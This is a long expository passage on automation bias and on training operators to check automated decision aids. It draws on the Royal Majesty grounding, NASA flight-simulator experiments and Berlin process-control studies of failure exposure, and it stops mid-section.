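# Training operators to search systematically and to explore alternatives before accepting automated recommendations

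## Automation bias in supervisory control, and what training is meant to change

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing the other information available. It matters most in supervisory control, where a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, while the system carries out the task. Airline pilots, chemical-plant operators and air-defence crews spend much of their working time doing this. Their equipment often includes a decision aid, an automated system that alerts them to a problem or recommends a response. These aids are usually right, and relying on them usually helps. Harm occurs in the few cases where the aid is wrong or fails to flag a problem, and the person does not notice.

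Better equipment can make those cases rarer. Training is the other common remedy. It rests on the assumption that an operator who has learned about the problem will act differently at the console months later, which is hard to confirm.

### A night watch on the Royal Majesty

The officer of the watch on a modern ship is a supervisory controller. In June 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The autopilot steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind, sea and current, while the officer plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, watched the radar, looked for the expected buoys and took reports from the lookouts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) and in a *Safety Recommendation* to the Coast Guard.

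About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS receiver's antenna cable separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch, and the map on the central console kept showing the ship on its track. By the following evening the ship was about 17 miles off track, and at about 22:25 it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million.

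A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. The chief officer made one at about 18:45, when a radar target appeared where the console placed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He never identified it by eye, partly because of glare on the water and partly because the console's data made confirmation seem unnecessary. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For more than thirty hours, no officer noticed that the satellite position had been lost, and nothing on the console changed to alert them.

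Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated function less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. It concerns how often a person checks, whereas automation bias concerns what goes into the decision. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both involve attention. On their account, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias depends on similar processes, since a person who attends only to the aid's output misses the evidence against it. Both also depend on characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation, which interact over time. For example, when an aid has been right for months, its user has little reason to check other sources and so may not discover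 its errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Their theory suggests why training might have limited effect. If both problems depend partly on where operators direct their attention, an officer can believe in cross-checking and still fail to do it on a busy night.

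### Three ways of following wrong advice

The same commission error can happen in three ways, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* seem to have gone wrong in all three.

The simplest is not looking at other information. The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which works out position from land-based radio stations and does not depend on satellites. The second officer, who took over the watch at 20:00, knew that Loran-C was accurate in those waters, yet he testified that he did not make a practice of checking the GPS against it. He also used only one of the ship's two radars and kept it on the 6-mile range, when the 12-mile range on either would have shown him Nantucket Island. (The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to square with a ship already many miles off its track.)

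Training against this failure has to build a habit of verification, which means comparing a recommendation with independent information before acting on it. Operators must know which sources are independent and check them at set times or on set cues, without waiting until they feel doubtful. A check can easily lose its independence. The master required his officers to plot their fixes by hand, apparently as a check on the system, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot was bound to agree with the console.

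An operator can also look at contrary evidence and discount it. During the second officer's watch, the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also had not seen the next buoy in the traffic lanes, although he told the master that he had. The NTSB held that the unfamiliar lights and the missing buoy should have taken precedence over the console display. More looking would have added little, because he already had the evidence. Training has to change how much weight operators give such evidence. It might teach them how the aid fails and which observations should outrank it, and make it normal to call the master when in doubt.

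Operators can also look at a display without taking in what it shows. The GPS receiver itself displayed the letters SOL and DR, the codes for an invalid satellite position and for dead reckoning. The officers used that receiver's data for their hourly plots, and each of them testified that he did not see SOL. Poor design explains part of this, because the receiver stood at a distance from the officer and showed dead-reckoned coordinates in the same size and format as satellite ones. But telling the officers to check more often would only have sent them back to a panel they were already reading. Training has to change how operators read the display, for instance by having them state the reading they expect before they look, or by showing them what the panel looks like when the receiver has failed.

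Investigators cannot always tell these failures apart. For example, an officer who considered and dismissed a lookout's report leaves the same evidence as one who barely noticed it. The distinction still matters, because a course aimed at one failure may not reduce the others.

The second officer's preparation consisted of reading the manuals, watching other officers and using the equipment under their supervision in routine conditions. The NTSB concluded that he probably had very little experience in recognising malfunctions and coping with them. He lacked failure exposure, which is training in which the aid is made to fail so that trainees experience its errors. One reason to offer it is the first-failure effect, in which operators respond especially poorly to the first error of an aid that has so far been right. Simulator training can let them experience that first error before they face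 one at sea.

### What a check is worth

No operator can check everything, and a person who tried would neglect the rest of the job. Whether a given check is worth making depends on four quantities. It pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of checking.

In an invented example of an hourly position check, the aid gives one wrong fix in 10,000, so p is 0.0001. Comparing the fix with a second receiver exposes the error nine times in ten, so d is 0.9. The comparison takes two minutes of an officer's time, worth $2. One unnoticed error in a hundred leads to a $7 million grounding, so L, the average loss from an unnoticed error, is $70,000. The expected gain from a single check is 0.0001 × 0.9 × $70,000, or $6.30, about three times its cost.

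The hourly check will not seem worthwhile to the officer. Someone who stands eight hours of watch a day for 200 days a year makes 1,600 checks a year and encounters a wrong fix about once in six years. The thousands of checks in between confirm what the display already showed. The officer spends two minutes on the check every hour, but the saving appears only as an average over many officers and years, and it goes to the shipping company. The calculation also depends heavily on guesses that nobody can make with confidence. If one unnoticed error in a thousand led to a grounding, the gain would fall to 63 cents and the check would cost more than it saved.

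The probability p that the displayed position is wrong also changes during the night. It rises steeply when an expected buoy fails to appear. If it rises to one in ten, the same two-minute comparison is worth $6,300. A sensible officer might therefore check sparingly in routine conditions but immediately when anything is out of place. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers did not make that immediate check.

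Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist who studied how operators sample their instruments, argued that infrequent checking can be rational. A person with several tasks should rarely check a component that rarely fails, and will occasionally miss a failure even when doing the job properly. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show that an operator was complacent, a critic has to work out how often a good monitor would have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

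*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task among several, using a cost function to score each way of dividing attention. The best pattern of looking in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the formula above a lower p makes each check worth less. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that scored worse on the cost function. Whether operators are judged complacent may therefore depend on which cost function the analyst chooses.

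Checking can also take more time than it is worth when the stakes are low. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a fault-detection study that also recorded eye movements, questions whether an inspector should spend much time looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI system might have missed.

The formula also helps to classify the kinds of training. Failure exposure changes the trainee's belief about p. Systematic search, which means scanning every part of an image in a fixed order, aims to raise d. Skill-based training, in which operators practise doing the automated task by hand, also aims to raise d, and it may lower c because a practised person checks faster. Other courses teach operators to explore the solution space, the set of feasible answers to a problem, of which an aid usually shows one or a few.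 An operator who has worked out a second answer can compare the recommendation with it. Training does little to change L, though an employer can make operators feel more of it by holding them accountable for what they accept.

### The same problem with current AI

Much of the research on automation bias predates modern AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnostics. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

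In that experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the error rate of the suggestions on the opening screens was not associated with how well the annotators performed, a null result that bears on training. Bengio and colleagues also report research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so the evidence on first encounters with errors is mixed. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* were crowdworkers on a low-stakes task, in conditions quite different from those on a ship's bridge.

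The finding on effort fits the argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) that overreliance results from a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain. This would explain why adding explanations to an AI system's answers has often failed to help. If working through the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, the user has no new reason to do it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds the same idea into a simulation. Each user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or spends effort verifying it. Collective overreliance means that the population stops verifying answers and accepts them unchecked instead.

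Long use of automation may also weaken operators' ability to check its recommendations. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Such a decline lowers d in the formula while attention is on p.

The remedies researchers have proposed include greater accountability and teaching people to use AI tools well, often called AI literacy. Bengio and colleagues say that the usefulness of these methods depends heavily on context. People often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to work without it loses some of the benefit and runs against their incentives. Few studies have followed users for long, so it is difficult to tell a passing adjustment from a lasting change in behaviour.

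### Five yardsticks for training

Whether a course has worked depends a good deal on what the evaluator measures. Possible measures are what trainees know, how much they say they trust the aid, whether they check its recommendations, how many errors they make when it is wrong, and how well they perform when it is right.

Knowledge is the easiest to test, because a written quiz is enough. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* would have correctly answered a question on the accuracy of Loran-C.

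Stated trust, which is measured by questionnaire, carries some information, since people with favourable attitudes corrected fewer errors in *Bias in the Loop*. But that is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that lowering one person's rating will change their behaviour. A trainee who has just heard about an aid's failures may well rate it lower and still accept its advice, because checking is as tedious as it was before the course.

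Verification behaviour is the first of the five to concern action. Researchers can measure it by logging which screens a person opens or by tracking their eye movements. More checking should reduce errors only if the checks draw on independent information and the person takes it in. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* would have looked like diligent checking in a log, even though they did not draw on independent information.

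Operators' errors when the aid is wrong come closest to what an employer cares about, but they are hard to measure because real failures are rare. If one position fix in 10,000 were wrong, a shipping line would wait years to learn whether a course had helped. Experimenters therefore plant errors, but if they plant many, participants learn to expect them, as operators on a quiet night watch do not. An error count also does not show why the errors occurred. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, incorrect AI output hurt performance or left it unchanged, but there was little sign that participants relied on the system too much.

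Performance should also be measured when the aid is right, because anyone can avoid commission errors by rejecting all advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100. An operator who always follows it gets 95 right. After a course on the aid's failures, the same operator overrules four of the five wrong recommendations and finds the correct answer each time, but also overrules ten of the good ones and gets those cases wrong. The operator now makes four-fifths fewer errors on wrong advice but gets only 89 cases right overall. Whether this is a worse result depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as overruling good advice, the operator has avoided forty units of harm and added ten.

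## Flight-simulator experiments: warnings about the bias, prompts to verify and longer practice

The cheapest form of training is a briefing in which an instructor tells operators that people rely too heavily on automation, describes the errors that result and asks them to check its output. In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested this approach on a desktop flight task that let them count every error.

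### How often people err with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, first asked whether automation contributes to omission errors, since people also miss things without an aid. She tested 80 undergraduates, one at a time, on a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Another quarter showed gauges, and the students had to press a button whenever a needle entered its red zone. A third showed a map, and they had to press another button as the aircraft passed each waypoint. For half the students, the last quarter showed messages from an automated monitoring aid that reported events and identified which button to press.

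Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with a total of 100 events. The aid gave a correct message for 88 events, no message for six and a wrong message for six. Skitka warned the students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directions, and told them that the instruments were always accurate. The students therefore did not have to work out which source to trust more, and they could detect any wrong message by glancing at another part of the same screen.

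Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still increased the average number of correct responses overall. The middle row comes from subtracting the first row from the third.

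| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users of the aid gained about eleven events and lost about six. In a real cockpit, whether that was worthwhile would depend on which events they lost.

On average, the students guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They followed it even though they underestimated it, so they didn't err because they thought it was infallible. This suggests that a course aimed mainly at lowering people's opinion of an aid may not prevent such errors.

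Other beliefs did correlate with errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka interpreted this last result as a sign that the people who found the aid most reliable erred least, but that reverses its direction, because her table correlates errors with the estimated share of failures. It's also unclear whether this belief led to fewer errors or resulted from checking the gauges, since the students gave their estimates after flying and those who had been checking would have caught more failures.

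### Three briefings and the word "Verify"

The second experiment in the report tested training. Skitka recruited 144 students for the same task, now with four flights. The aid was again silent six times and wrong six times. Forty-eight students worked alone and the other 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

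All the students heard that the aid was good but imperfect and that the instruments were always right. The instructions then differed in three ways:

- The first group heard that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map.
- The second group heard that they must verify every directive.
- The third group heard that decision makers tend to over-rely on automated aids and that this leads to omission and commission errors, which the experimenter explained. They also learned how to prevent both, by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent and by verifying every directive.

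The briefing on automation bias contained the order to verify and the reasons for it. It was purely verbal, and the students who received it then had the same five-minute practice session as everyone else. Separately, half of all students in the experiment saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive from the aid.

In Skitka's study, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The instructions, the on-screen prompt and the presence of a second crew member made no detectable difference to these omission errors. Only the briefing about the bias reduced commission errors; the prompt and the second crew member had no effect. Students who had the briefing followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could.

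The briefing therefore cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, a large effect for a few minutes of talk. But the briefed students still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives, even though they had learned what a commission error was in the same session and the contrary evidence was on the screen.

Skitka reports an F value (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 12.80 for training, but her group means and standard deviations imply a value of only about 3.8, if each group contained 32 crews or solo students. At that value, the briefed group still did reliably better than the group told it could verify. It also averaged 0.72 fewer errors than the group told it must verify, but that difference could be due to chance. So the evidence is fairly good that an order to verify, together with the reasons, works better than a mention that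 verification is possible. The evidence that the reasons added much to the order is weaker.

The null result for omission errors needs similar caution. A large benefit is unlikely, but given the group sizes and the variation in scores, the experiment would probably not have detected an improvement as small as half an error per person.

Skitka does not break down the results by training group for the events on which the aid was right, so the experiment cannot show whether the briefed students relied on the aid more appropriately. She also did not retest them a week or a month later.

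The second crew member's failure to reduce misses is surprising. If two people watched independently and each missed 1.85 events in six, or about 31%, both would overlook only about 10% of events. The pairs missed far more than that. The co-pilots had sums to do, which may have distracted them. Skitka also points to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a task. In earlier work that she cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups as they did alone. An employer who relies on a second person as a safeguard has to make sure that person actually looks.

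### Conflicting accounts, and a test with airline crews

Later writers have drawn seemingly opposite lessons from this work. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI advice in hiring, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) say that participants who learned about automation bias "performed better" than the others, but this is true only of commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which is consistent with the fact that a briefing can reduce errors by a third without eliminating them.

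The two primary accounts of the student experiment agree. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues, reports that training focused on the bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged, and that teams did no better than people working alone.

A companion study with professionals better supports the claim that nothing helped. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, 2001) tested airline crews in a more realistic NASA simulator, with similar training about the bias and prompts to verify. Neither intervention had a detectable effect. All the crews had two members, so the study could not compare them with solo pilots.

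For training operators, the result from professional pilots probably matters more than the result from students. A student new to an aid has no habits to overcome and knows little about it beyond the warning. An airline pilot has years of experience in which the equipment was nearly always right, and a short briefing has to outweigh that experience. Pilots will also have been told many times to cross-check their instruments, so the briefing may have added little. These explanations are guesses. Simulator studies with professional crews are also usually small, so they can miss a modest benefit.

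Pilots' accounts of what they did are a poor substitute for watching them. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998), pilots of highly automated aircraft who explained their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who followed a false warning might therefore sincerely report having seen evidence that confirmed it. If an airline evaluated a course by asking pilots whether they had verified the aid's advice, it could wrongly conclude that the course had worked.

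The same study tested whether accountability would make pilots more careful. Imposing it did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to err. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only in an analysis after the fact, and it may simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Similarly, in Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring software, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking, but telling them about possible system errors did. The two studies suggest that it is easier for an instructor to tell people about a machine's faults than to make them feel responsible.

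### Why a warning might help with wrong advice but not with silence

A commission error begins with a message that appears at a definite moment and names an instrument, so a trainee who has resolved to check knows when and where to look. Before an omission error, no message appears and the screen looks just as it does when all is well, so the trainee has to remember to look while tracking a moving target with a joystick.

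Skitka's first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much more effort it takes to catch events the aid fails to announce than to catch its wrong directives. Over the eight flights, the aid issued 94 directives, of which six were wrong. A student who checked every directive would make 94 glances and find one error for about every 16. Monitoring the gauges was harder because a needle that entered the red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody responded. To be sure of catching every such event unaided, a student would have to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the session. Four of the six unannounced events involved gauges (the other two were waypoints on the map), so the student would find one for about every 100 glances. Each glance would also take the student's eyes off the tracking task.

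A briefing can give people a reason to check, but it cannot give them more attention. If checking a directive takes little attention, a slightly stronger reason may be enough to get people to do it, but it may not be enough to get them to scan constantly, which takes much more. This would produce the pattern in the student data, though these experiments did not measure where the students were looking.

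The word "Verify" did not reduce commission errors, even though it appeared at exactly the right moment. One likely reason is that it appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt. Most directives were correct, so a student who checked them would usually have found the aid right and learned to ignore the prompt. Students could also press the button without looking at anything. And because the prompt appeared only with directives, it could not help when the aid gave none.

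This explanation assumes that people who follow wrong advice have not looked at the other evidence. They might instead have looked and decided to believe the aid. Skitka tried to distinguish these possibilities with written scenarios that put the contrary evidence on the page, where the students could not overlook it. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

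The students usually followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people don't generally discount other information because a computer disagrees with it, and that the commission errors in her simulator came from a failure to look. She found this encouraging because designers and trainers can do more about a failure to look than about a deep preference for machines.

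The argument is plausible, but the scenarios left out most of what makes supervisory control difficult. The students had no joystick to operate and no time limit, and they could read the reliability of both sources in the same sentence. The studies show that people will use contrary evidence when it is presented to them with a numerical reliability, but they cannot establish that the students in the simulator had failed to see the gauges. The average also hid some disagreement in the airliner scenario, where scores clustered on either side of zero because some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. A course that only taught people to look at the gauges might do little for those who lean towards the computer.

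The scenarios also suggested a different cause of commission errors. In the simulator, the aid's wrong messages always prompted an action, while the instruments usually indicated doing nothing or doing something else, so the students may have followed the aid because they preferred to act. In the nuclear scenario, the students tended to favour whichever source indicated shutting down the reactor. They leaned towards the computer (0.36) when it indicated a shutdown and almost equally towards the gauges (−0.38) when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, people were inclined to pull over on weak evidence if the neighbourhood was safe, but not if it was dangerous.

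If some commission errors come from a preference for action, a warning about automation addresses only part of the problem. Trainees would also need to practice cases in which the aid recommends action but the right response is to do nothing. These would have to be mixed with cases in which the recommended action is correct, because an operator who learns only to resist alarms will eventually resist a true one.

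Skitka concluded that omission and commission errors are more alike than different, since both result from poor vigilance. Her training result does not quite fit this conclusion. If the two errors had the same cause, a briefing that described and gave advice on both might have been expected to reduce both. The difference in effort could explain the mismatch. People may fail to look in both cases, but find it much easier to correct the failure when a message reminds them.

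### More practice, and practice at dividing attention

Constant scanning may be too much for people who are new to a task. Studies have found little evidence that longer practice helps, although it might make the joystick work more automatic and leave more attention for the gauges. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) gave people up to 60 minutes of training on a flight simulation and found no reduction in complacency.

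In a later experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, along with ten minutes of flying by hand. The participants had to detect malfunctions in an automated monitoring system while tracking a target and managing fuel. Each participant worked with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Highly reliable automation increased complacency. Singh and colleagues mention no benefit from the longer training in their summary of the results, though this is weaker evidence than a reported comparison of the two groups would be. Participants with the highly reliable automation also found the work less demanding by the end, so the lighter workload evidently did not improve their monitoring.

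Longer practice may even work against checking, because it gives people more experience of an aid that is right. Suppose that trainees begin with no opinion about an aid and then see it succeed n times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, puts the chance of a failure on the next occasion at

1 / (n + 2)

After 48 successes and no failures, the estimated risk of failure is one in 50. After 98 successes it is one in 100, so about twice as much practice halves both the apparent risk and the apparent value of checking. The trainees are reasoning correctly from their experience, but that experience lacks the failures that failure exposure is meant to provide.

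Another approach is to train people to divide their attention. In variable-priority training, trainees practise several tasks at once while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most. A trainee might put most effort into tracking for a few minutes, then into the gauges, then into fuel. The aim is for trainees to learn how much their performance on each task suffers when they neglect it, and to move their attention deliberately instead of leaving it on the most demanding task. This is better suited to reducing omission errors than a briefing is, because trainees practise what they find hard, which is leaving the joystick task to check gauges that are probably fine.

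Metzger and colleagues (2000) tested the method on automation complacency. They found a trend towards better monitoring, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The method may still work, since a single experiment can easily miss a modest effect. But this result is weaker support for a training programme than the student briefing, which reduced one kind of error for the length of a session.

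## Process-control experiments: letting trainees experience the aid's failures

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested failure exposure in several experiments published between 2006 and 2012. Their simulation logged every instrument reading an operator opened, so they could directly observe what operators checked as well as count errors.

### The plant, the aid and the checks

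The plant is a desktop simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits, and they normally run automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor fails. The operator then has to identify the cause and order the right repair.

An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) does part of this work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes the usual sequence. A master alarm goes off, and the operator clicks an icon to acknowledge it. AFIRA then displays a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions. The operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand, chooses a repair order from a menu and sends it. If the diagnosis was right, the repair is complete after 60 seconds, and the operator confirms that all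 readings are back in range and switches off the alarm. Throughout, the operator must also record one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments.

The operator can test each diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes, none of which depend on AFIRA. In one later test, for example, AFIRA proposed a fault that would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level, but the flow meter showed a much lower value. These readings and graphs appear only when the operator clicks on them, and disappear after ten seconds.

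The Berlin group worked out which readings an operator needs in order to verify each diagnosis, and scored people against that list:

verification score = relevant readings opened / all relevant readings

An operator who opens three of four relevant readings before ordering the repair scores 0.75. A score of 1 means a complete check, and lower scores indicate greater complacency.

This score treats a complete check of every diagnosis as the right amount of checking. By Moray's argument, a good monitor with other work to do might reasonably check less. But the experimenters had warned everyone to cross-check AFIRA, so a low score at least shows that people did not do as they were asked. The score also cannot show whether the operator took in a reading, only that a click put it on the screen, and this weakness mattered in the later experiments.

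### Wrong diagnoses in training

The group's first training experiment had 24 participants. Some of them saw AFIRA give wrong diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that it might fail. In the test afterward, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did.

In an exploratory analysis, Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen wrong diagnoses did not look at the plant any more often while AFIRA was reporting no fault. They had become warier of its diagnoses but still relied on it to alert them to faults.

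The evidence on commission errors is weaker. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. These five had generally verified AFIRA's diagnoses less well than the others. This links poor checking to error but does not show that the training prevented errors, and an experiment of this size could hardly have shown that.

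### What 24 people can show

Suppose 24 people are split evenly into two groups. Five of the 12 who only hear a warning follow a wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 12 who have experienced failures. Chance alone could easily produce this difference, even though an employer would welcome a course that cut errors by four-fifths.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the training made no difference. There are 134,596 ways to choose which six of the 24 people err. In 9,504 of these, five of the six are in the warned group, and in another 924 all six are. Together these make up 7.7% of the total. Counting equally lopsided splits in the opposite direction doubles the figure, so the two-sided p is about 0.155, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

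With 12 people in each group and one error among the trained, seven of the warned people would have to err for the result to pass that threshold (p = 0.027). Doubling the sample would also be enough. At the same error rates as in the example, ten of 24 warned people and two of 24 trained people would err, and p would fall to about 0.017.

The first training experiment, with only five errors, was even less able to detect a difference in errors. If its groups were equal in size, the difference could have been significant only if all five errors were in the same group. Checking is easier to study with few people because each participant gets a graded score across many faults, whereas a single planted error gives only a yes-or-no result per person. This helps to explain why small experiments on failure exposure report changes in checking more often than changes in errors. It also makes a null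 result for errors in such an experiment weak evidence that the training failed.

### Missed alarms in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey next examined the opposite failure, in which AFIRA gives no warning when something is wrong. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the prescribed procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session on another day, they learned to use AFIRA, and the experimenters told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it.

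Training with AFIRA included ten faults. Half the students saw it report and diagnose all ten correctly. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters had them write down every fault and gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit. The students therefore both experienced the misses and were told about them. A course that included silent failures without this feedback might achieve less, since some trainees would never find out that a fault had occurred.

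The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if they did not switch to alarm mode before a reading passed the outer limit of its range. The table gives the counts that fit the published percentages, and these suggest that the researchers could not score every student on every fault.

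| Measure | Experienced missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute between alarms | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% (2 of 11) | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% (2 of 11) | 22% (2 of 9) |

The students who had experienced misses looked at the plant about a third more often while AFIRA was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first unreported fault. The difference in overlooked faults was statistically significant even in this tiny sample (two-sided p of about 0.009). The briefing in Skitka's experiment did not change how often people made this kind of error.

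By the aid's second miss, the students who had only heard the warning had nearly caught up with those who had experienced failures in training. One real failure during the test seems to have taught them the same lesson. The two missed faults may have differed in difficulty, but the trained students did equally well on both, which suggests that the faults were comparable. If so, the training helped by letting students learn from a first failure during practice, which could matter a great deal in a real plant, where that failure could do harm.

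Experiencing missed alarms did not improve how students handled diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to AFIRA's diagnosis. When AFIRA gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in each group.

The checking figures are the better test of the training, because the researchers collected them before AFIRA had failed in the session. By the time of the wrong diagnosis, every student had experienced two missed alarms in the test, so the comparison was no longer between people with and without experience of failure. It is still remarkable that 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis when AFIRA had just failed to report the previous fault.

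Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. How closely students watched for unreported faults was unrelated to whether they followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Rehearsing every function

Each kind of failure thus made trainees more careful about the function that had failed and left the other alone. Laplace's formula offers a simple account of this, if people keep a separate tally for each function. After n trials with k failures, the estimated chance that the next one fails is

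(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A trainee who has seen AFIRA miss two of ten faults puts the chance that it will miss the next one at 3 in 12, or 25%, while a trainee who has seen it miss none of ten puts the chance at 1 in 12, or about 8%. Neither has seen a wrong diagnosis, so they have no reason to differ in how carefully they check AFIRA's diagnoses. On this account, the narrow effect comes from trainees reasoning well from the evidence in their training.

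Bahner and colleagues also regard the narrowness as desirable, because appropriate trust means trusting the parts of a system that work. They contrast it with Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's earlier finding that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others. If distrust did spread, a course covering one failure could make trainees careful about everything, but they would also waste time checking functions that never go wrong.

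The training designer therefore has to list what the aid does for the operator and make each function fail at least once, which lengthens the syllabus. An aid that detects faults, diagnoses them, recommends actions and carries them out can fail in at least four ways: it can miss a fault, name the wrong cause, recommend the wrong step, or report a step as done when it has not worked. A trainee who has practised only with missed faults may be no better prepared for a wrong diagnosis.

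It is less clear how finely the syllabus has to be divided. The Berlin experiments compared alarms with diagnoses, and did not test whether someone who has seen AFIRA misdiagnose an oxygen valve becomes more careful about its diagnoses of nitrogen leaks. If that lesson doesn't carry over, trainees would have to practise each case separately, and no course could cover every case in a large plant. The evidence for narrow effects also comes from only two experiments with about two dozen people each, and one of them found the effect only in an exploratory analysis. Training every function is still the cautious choice, because it only adds some simulator time if the effects turn out to be broader.

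### Trust recovers, but checking holds up

The formula also predicts that the effect will fade. After another 100 alarms without a miss, the trainee who saw two misses would put the risk at 3 in 112 and the other at 1 in 112. The first estimate is still three times the second, but both are so low that checking may hardly seem worthwhile.

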